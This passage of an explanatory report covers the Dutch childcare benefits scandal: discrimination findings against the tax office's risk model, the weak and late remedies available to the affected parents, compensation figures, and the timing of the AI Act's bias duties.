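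The Institute concluded that there was a presumption of indirect discrimination, so the tax office would have to disprove it in each complaint. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, as the Bulgarian case confirmed, but the office would struggle to show that using citizenship as a sign of fraud was necessary, or that ruining a family over a missing signature was proportionate. US families challenging the unequal effect of a public benefits program would generally have to prove intent to discriminate before a court considered those questions.

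### Strong rules, weak remedies

The Dutch findings came long after the harm. Parents could not learn why the office had selected them, so they had no reason to suspect the model. Even the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights waited about five months for its first set of data. The Institute states that its decisions on discrimination complaints are not binding.

DutchNews (2022) reported that ministers acknowledged institutional racism at the tax office in May 2022, but that a court in The Hague ruled the office could not be criminally prosecuted. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 had received at least €30,000 in compensation. The money came from a government scheme set up after the political scandal, not from discrimination cases the parents had won.

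In 2026 the Dutch home affairs minister refused to make a "discrimination test" compulsory for public bodies, although parliament had asked for it, according to DutchNews (2026). The test consists of four group sessions in which officials look for unfair treatment in their own procedures. The AI Act's bias duties may not apply to a benefits model already in use until August 2030, 17 years after the Dutch tax office introduced its benefits model.
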